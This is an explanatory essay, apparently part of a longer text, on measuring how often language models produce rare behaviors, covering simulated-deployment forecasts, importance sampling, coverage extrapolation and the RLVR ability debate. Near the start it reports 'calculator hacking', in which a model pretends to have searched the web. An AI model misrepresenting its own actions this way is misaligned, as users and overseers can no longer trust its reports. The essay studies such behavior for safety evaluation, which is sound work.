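A developer can also measure how often a behavior occurs across realistic conversations without estimating p for any one of them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations with earlier models, removed identifying information, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded the reply for 20 kinds of misbehavior. The share of bad replies is the forecast of the rate in deployment. The study analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

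The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates measured after release. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, it was no more accurate than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, partly because many rates had hardly changed.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how tools respond. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Simulating more conversations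 would not have fixed the errors caused by these differences, since the added conversations would have gone through the same faulty simulation.

Williams and colleagues set the threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehavior at about 0.003%, or 1 in 33,000 conversations. By the rule of three over n, seeing no cases in 100,000 conversations rules out rates above this threshold at 95% confidence. A behavior just below the threshold could still occur almost 30,000 times in a billion conversations. They also note that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. The chance of including at least one case is about 10%. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterward, which is importance sampling applied to prompts.

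### What direct estimates require

All of these methods need a rule that marks each output yes or no, so they can't estimate the probability of a harm that nobody has thought to define. Xun and colleagues also tried two behaviors that only a grading model could recognize, encouraging suicide and claiming to have a body. Every method did worse on them than on the main benchmark, although the behaviors occurred 22 and 86 times per 100,000 responses. One reason was that the responses were longer. Grading errors inflate these estimates just as they inflate coverage, so nobody can measure a p far below the grader's rate of false alarms, however accurate the importance sampling is.

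Importance sampling also needs P(x), the target's probability for text that another model wrote, and commercial services often don't provide it. Angell and colleagues also need access to the model's internals to build the proposal. For a model that reasons before answering, the calculation must include the probability of the whole chain of reasoning, which can be thousands of tokens long. Angell and colleagues describe how to do this but did not test it. Replaying conversations needs no probabilities, but the most representative conversations are private. With 100,000 public WildChat conversations per model, Williams and colleagues' average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

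The hardest requirement of importance sampling is a proposal that produces the behavior being measured. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that turns any input into a string of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen string, so importance sampling would return zero, even though treating the function's output as random gives a sensible estimate of 1 in 2^256. An importance sampling estimate of zero can mean that the behavior is impossible, or only that the proposal never found it. ARC is interested in activation methods because they don't have to find an example of the behavior.

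## Claims that a base model would eventually produce a behavior

Coverage also comes up in arguments about where a behavior comes from. Suppose a post-trained model reliably solves problems that its base model almost never solves on the first try. The argument that training didn't create this ability has four steps:

1. The base model's coverage rises with the number of samples.
2. A curve fitted to that coverage keeps rising.
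3. The base model would therefore solve the problems eventually, so the ability is already there.
4. Post-training therefore only made the ability show up more often.

This argument is most convincing when it doesn't need the fitted curve. If researchers draw a thousand samples per problem from the base model and find sound solutions to everything the trained model can solve, they have observed the ability directly, and training is needed only to explain why it became common. The argument is much weaker for problems the base model has never solved, because it then depends on the curve, and the exponentiated power law rises to 100% whatever data it is fitted to.

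### Base models with 10,000 samples per problem

Brown and colleagues tested both base and post-trained models, and some of the sharpest gains came from small models. The last column of the table shows extrapolations from an exponentiated power law drawn through the two coverage figures in each row.

| Base model and task | One sample | 10,000 samples | Problems solved | Samples for 90% coverage |
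|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, MATH | 0.27% | 57% | 73 of 128 | about 7 million |
| Gemma-2B, CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% | 10 of 140 | about 10^15 |
| All eight Pythia models, CodeContests | 0% | 0% | 0 of 140 | no curve |

Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, wrote programs that pass the tests on ten of these problems. The claim that it would eventually do so on the other 130 depends on extrapolating the coverage curve, and "eventually" here means drawing something like a million samples a second for 30 years on each problem.

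The Pythia result on MATH is harder to interpret because Brown and colleagues graded only the final answer. Many of the answers are small whole numbers, which a model can get right by luck. A model that writes the right number by luck once in 5,000 samples has an 86% chance of getting credit within 10,000. Brown and colleagues checked reasoning by hand only for a much stronger, post-trained model on easier problems, so their check doesn't show how many of the 73 problems Pythia-160M solved by reasoning. Gemma-2B's programs had to pass a set of tests, which is much harder to do by luck, so the ten problems it solved are better evidence of ability than Pythia's 73.

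A coverage curve can't be fitted to the Pythia models' results on CodeContests, because their coverage is zero and the logarithm of zero is undefined. The results only give an upper bound on p. Each model failed all 1.4 million attempts, so its average p over the 140 problems is below about 2 in a million at 95% confidence.

The only remaining argument that Pythia would eventually write a correct program is that softmax gives every token a nonzero probability. That argument fails on this task because truncated sampling sets the probability of some tokens to zero.

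### Base models that overtake their trained versions

The best evidence for the argument comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The paper studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful responses more likely. For mathematics, it compares base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with versions that went straight from pretraining to RLVR.

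The trained models were well ahead with one sample, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of samples grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 samples. On AIME24, the 2024 edition of an American mathematics competition, one trained model started nearly 30 points ahead but still fell behind.

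These results involve no extrapolation, because Yue and colleagues drew as many samples per problem as the largest k on each curve. That was 128 for most of the mathematics benchmarks and 1,024 for the two smallest, AIME24 and AMC23. A separate comparison of training methods used values of k up to 256. The table shows the part of that comparison for Qwen2.5-7B trained with GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm.

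| Model | Omni-MATH, 1 sample | Omni-MATH, 256 samples | MATH500, 1 sample | MATH500, 256 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 training steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 training steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

More training raised single-attempt success and lowered coverage at 256 samples. But the base model didn't always lead. All six algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared were slightly ahead of it on MATH500 at 256 samples, and three of the six were ahead on the Omni-MATH test set by less than a point.

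For AIME24, Yue and colleagues list the problems that each model solved at least once. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30, and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. The argument is strongest for these 19 problems. A similar list for programming contains one problem that only the trained model solved, but the starting models for programming had already received some post-training, so this list provides little evidence about base models.

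Lucky guesses can substantially raise coverage on AIME24. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would be right once in 1,000 tries on average. With 1,024 tries per problem, its expected coverage would be 64%, or about 19 of the 30 problems. Real models don't guess evenly, but with this many tries, raw coverage can't be used to distinguish reasoning from luck.

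To account for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues first asked the base model for answers without any reasoning and removed the problems it could occasionally guess. This left 18 problems, and the curves looked much the same. They then read the successful solutions to the hardest remaining problems, those with a success rate below 5%. The base model had solved seven of these. One was unclear, and five of the other six had at least one valid solution. The same check on GSM8K found valid reasoning on 24 of 25 problems. These numbers are small, but they suggest that most of the base model's successes were not lucky guesses.

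### Low perplexity is not high probability

Yue and colleagues also make a broader claim, that all of the trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model. Their evidence is perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is per token:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(token)),

where the sum runs over the T tokens of the response and each probability is conditional on the tokens before it. They took two AIME24 problems, generated 16 responses to each from both models, and computed the perplexity of all the responses under the base model. The trained model's responses fell in the lower part of the base model's own range. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model is highly likely to generate responses like these.

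That conclusion doesn't follow from low perplexity, which means that a text contains few improbable tokens. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a run of 1,000 heads contains only the likelier outcome, so its perplexity is 1.67, compared with about 1.96 for a typical sequence of 1,000 flips. Yet the chance of getting that run is about 1 in 10^222. How often a model writes low-perplexity texts of a given kind depends on their total probability, which two sets of 16 responses don't provide.

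A better use of the probabilities would be importance sampling. The trained model shows the behavior often, so it is a natural proposal distribution for estimating the base model's p, or at least a lower bound on it, although the usual difficulty with long responses would remain.

The claim that training narrows a model's abilities also depends on a fixed k. The trained model failed on four AIME24 problems that the base model solved. But a power law fitted to the trained model's coverage also rises to 100%, so extrapolating it would imply that the trained model eventually solves those four too, and that both models can solve the same problems. Yue and colleagues accept that with an astronomically large k, even tokens drawn uniformly at random would include a correct solution. They rightly rely on budgets of 128 to 1,024 samples instead, so their result supports a claim about those budgets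 only.

### Zero successes before training

RLVR has an obvious difficulty with problems that the model never solves. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, set it out for GRPO. The algorithm samples a group of responses to each problem, gives each a reward r of 1 or 0, and scales its update by

(r − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε),

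where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every response fails, every r and the mean are zero, so the update is zero as well. With 16 responses and a p of 1 in 10,000, this happens 99.8% of the time. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) draws a general conclusion, that ordinary RLVR can only exploit, preserve or collapse what the base distribution already contains.

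*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem for one kind of puzzle. It adapts Manufactoria, an old computer game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the colored tape they carry. The model has to write the factory as a program in a language that Sun and colleagues made up, so it can't have seen the language in pretraining. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept robots whose tape contains a given pattern of colors. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles with 128 samples each.

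Training with a reward only for fully correct programs made no progress, as the formula predicts. Sun and colleagues therefore first rewarded the share of test cases that each program passed. The model could learn from this reward, although fewer than 1% of its programs passed every test. The researchers then switched back to rewarding only fully correct programs. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more training steps, then rose suddenly. The final model solved all the test puzzles.

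This result refutes the idea that reinforcement learning can never take a model beyond what it could do in 128 samples, but not the claim that the original model would eventually have solved the puzzles. All 12,800 samples on the 100 test puzzles failed, which puts the average success rate per sample, p, below about 1 in 4,300 at 95% confidence but sets no lower limit. Training also made far more attempts than the evaluation did. At Sun and colleagues' default settings of 48 puzzles per step and 16 attempts per puzzle, 450 steps come to 345,600 attempts.

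The starting model was also post-trained, so this isn't strictly a test of a base model. On a harder family of puzzles, the model again started with no successes, and training with the same kind of partial reward didn't produce any. Zero coverage before training therefore didn't distinguish the puzzles the model could learn from those it couldn't.

Zero coverage in a finite number of samples also doesn't show that a model would never produce a behavior. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) tested a model that navigates mazes from images. On mazes beyond a certain length, the starting model's coverage stayed at exactly 0% up to 512 samples, while training raised success on mazes with two turns to about 10%. The paper concludes that valid solutions were totally absent "regardless of sampling budget". But 512 failures on a maze only put p, the chance that a single sample solves it,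 below about 0.6%.

### Gains hidden by losses

A model can learn to solve new problems during training even as its total coverage falls, if it stops solving a larger number of others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked individual problems while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, but more went from solved to unsolved.

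Chance would produce some of these changes without any training. A problem with a 1 in 500 chance of being solved per sample has a 60% chance of going unsolved in 256 samples, and then a 40% chance of being solved in the next 256. Chen, Zheng and colleagues include an analysis of this noise, but drawing several thousand more base-model samples on the problems that seemed new would be the most direct check.

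Chen, Zheng and colleagues' experiment on the training method is more persuasive. RLVR typically draws eight responses per problem. If even one of the eight succeeds, the model's success rate on that problem is probably high enough that at least one of 256 samples would almost certainly be correct, so more training on it can't add to coverage at that depth. But it can make the model's responses less varied. From epoch 5 to epoch 20, average single-attempt success on two benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while coverage at 256 samples fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight, coverage at 256 samples exceeded the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

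The gains from their full method were mostly small. On AIME 2025, coverage at 256 samples rose from 53.3% to 63.3% (from 16 problems to 19). On the three other benchmarks, the gain was at most 0.4 points.

Training on a teacher's solutions makes a larger difference. Cai and colleagues picked about 20 problems near or just beyond the limit of what a model could solve in 256 samples, trained it on a teacher's solutions to them, and then ran reinforcement learning. They did this three times for each of five starting models. Average coverage at 256 samples rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. If the whole gain came from the two AIME sets, which have 30 problems each, it would amount to about nine extra problems per model.

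Yue and colleagues similarly found that a model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, stayed clearly above its base model along the whole coverage curve. So even if RLVR mostly makes existing solutions more frequent, that isn't true of all post-training, at least at budgets of a few hundred samples.

### Problems that only the trained model solves

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that RLVR first narrows what a model can solve, then expands it if training continues. Supporters of this view often cite ProRL, which uses prolonged reinforcement learning. According to Sun and colleagues, ProRL expanded what a model could solve on letter-based puzzles where its base model did poorly.

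Yang (2026) is more skeptical. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang compared 20 released models, including the later ProRL v2, with the models they started from. Each model got eight attempts per problem on mathematics and physics. Yang then re-examined 121 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem.

| Result of the second look | Cases |
|---|---|
| The starting model solved the problem within 56 more samples | 87 |
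| The difference disappeared when Yang regenerated the responses | 22 |
| The two models' answers differed only in form | 9 |
| The difference was a real one in the physics | 3 |

With eight samples per problem, nearly all of the apparent new abilities were false alarms. The trained model failed all eight attempts at 153 problems that the starting model solved, slightly more than the 128 problems where the reverse happened.

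Many apparent differences in ability also came from the length limit. On problems where the trained models did better with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, they scored 68% and the starting models scored 44%. The starting models scored 80% on those problems when the limit was about 64,000 tokens. ProRL v2 trained with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, and its whole gain on physics at that limit came from finishing in time.

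Yang's comparison doesn't include base models, because all 20 starting models had already learned to reason at length. The main physics set also leaves out problems that another model of this kind never solved, where a new ability would be most likely to appear. On 671 physics problems without that filter, the net gain from problems that only the trained model could solve was still at most 1.8 percentage points.

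These results are more compatible with Sun and colleagues' than they first appear. On ordinary mathematics and physics problems, drawing a few dozen more samples usually shows that the starting model could already solve the problem. On an unfamiliar type of puzzle, training with partial credit produced an ability that the starting model hadn't shown in 128 samples per puzzle. Whether ProRL's gains are more like those on the puzzles or those on the physics problems depends on how often its base model succeeds when many more samples are drawn.

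### Rarity in bits

"Post-training only made it more frequent" could describe a change from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2, or from 1 in 10^30 to 1 in 2. A logarithmic scale shows the difference better. The rarity of a behavior in bits is

log2(1/p),

which is the number of fair coin flips that would all have to come up heads for an equally unlikely result.

| Single-attempt probability | Rarity | Comparable event |
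|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 bit | One coin flip |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 bits | A random guess at an AIME answer |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13 bits | About one success in the largest public samples |
| 1 in 1 billion | 30 bits | |
| 1 in 10^30 | 100 bits | Six or seven particular tokens from a random network |
| 1 in 10^94 | 312 bits | A particular 20-token sentence from a random network |

The random network in the table spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens, so each token it has to get right adds 15.6 bits.

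Each doubling of the number of samples offsets one bit of rarity. A behavior at 13 bits will therefore probably appear within 10,000 samples. At 100 bits, drawing a billion samples a second would take more than 20 trillion years to give an even chance of seeing the behavior at least once. The softmax argument applies equally to both behaviors and implies that the base model would eventually produce them.

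Bits also measure how much training has changed a model. If a base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and the trained model solves it half the time, training has removed nine bits of rarity, and it is reasonable to say the base model could already solve it. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the rarity started at no less than 12 bits and ended near zero, so training may have removed 12 bits or several hundred. In the first case, training made an existing ability reliable, while in the second it supplied nearly all of what distinguishes a solution from random text.

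An estimate with its uncertainty, such as "between 9 and 11 bits" or "at least 12", is more informative than a yes or no about whether a behavior is "in" the model, because no particular number of bits separates yes from no.

### What a defensible claim needs

The claim that Gemma-2B would eventually solve most of CodeContests can't be tested as it stands. To make it testable, its author would have to name a budget before drawing the samples, for example 100,000 attempts per problem. The author should also fix the prompt, the temperature, any truncation of the sampler and the length limit. Yang's results show how much the length limit can matter.

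The author should then fit more than one curve. The three curves in this table all pass through Gemma-2B's measured coverage at one and 10,000 samples. They are rough because the coverage at one sample is rounded.

| Curve | 100,000 samples | 1 million samples | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponentiated power law | 13.9% | 22.9% | 100% |
| Beta curve | 10.3% | 13.3% | 100% |
| Exponentiated power law with a 10% ceiling | 8.5% | 9.2% | 10% |

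At 100,000 samples, the forecasts are 19, 14 and 12 solved problems. Anyone making an honest claim from them would give the whole range and warn that other curves could give forecasts outside it.

The next test would draw another 90,000 samples on each of the 130 unsolved problems, about 12 million in total, which is a lot but possible for a model this small. It would probably distinguish the power law without a ceiling from the one with a ceiling, but not the one with a ceiling from the beta curve. Another test, which needs no new samples, would fit the curves to the first 100 samples per problem and check them against the 10,000 already drawn. In either test, a successful forecast would support extrapolating 10 to 100 times beyond the data, but would provide little evidence about a quadrillion samples.

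The author also needs to measure how often the grader accepts wrong outputs, which must be far less than one in k. Small grading choices can matter. Chen, Zheng and colleagues count a mathematics response as correct if any of its boxed answers matches the key. This raised the base model's scores on every benchmark, partly because base models often present correct answers in the wrong format. But it also allows a response several guesses if it boxes several answers.

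Finally, an evaluator should run the whole procedure on a control, a behavior that the model almost certainly lacks. For MATH, the evaluator could grade Pythia-160M's samples on each problem against the answer to a different problem, so that any success would be luck. If coverage on the mismatched answers reached, say, 40% at 10,000 samples, and if luck and real solving were independent, the measured 57% would correspond to real coverage of only about 28%. The evaluator could run this control by regrading the existing samples.

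The control also tests the extrapolation method. If the mismatched answers produced a rising curve, an exponentiated power law fitted to it would climb to 100%, predicting that Pythia-160M will eventually "solve" every problem with the answer to another one. If they produced no successes, there would be no curve to fit. The method therefore can't predict that a behavior will never appear. To pass the control, a method must be able to forecast that coverage will stay near zero at the stated budget, and drawing the samples must confirm the forecast.
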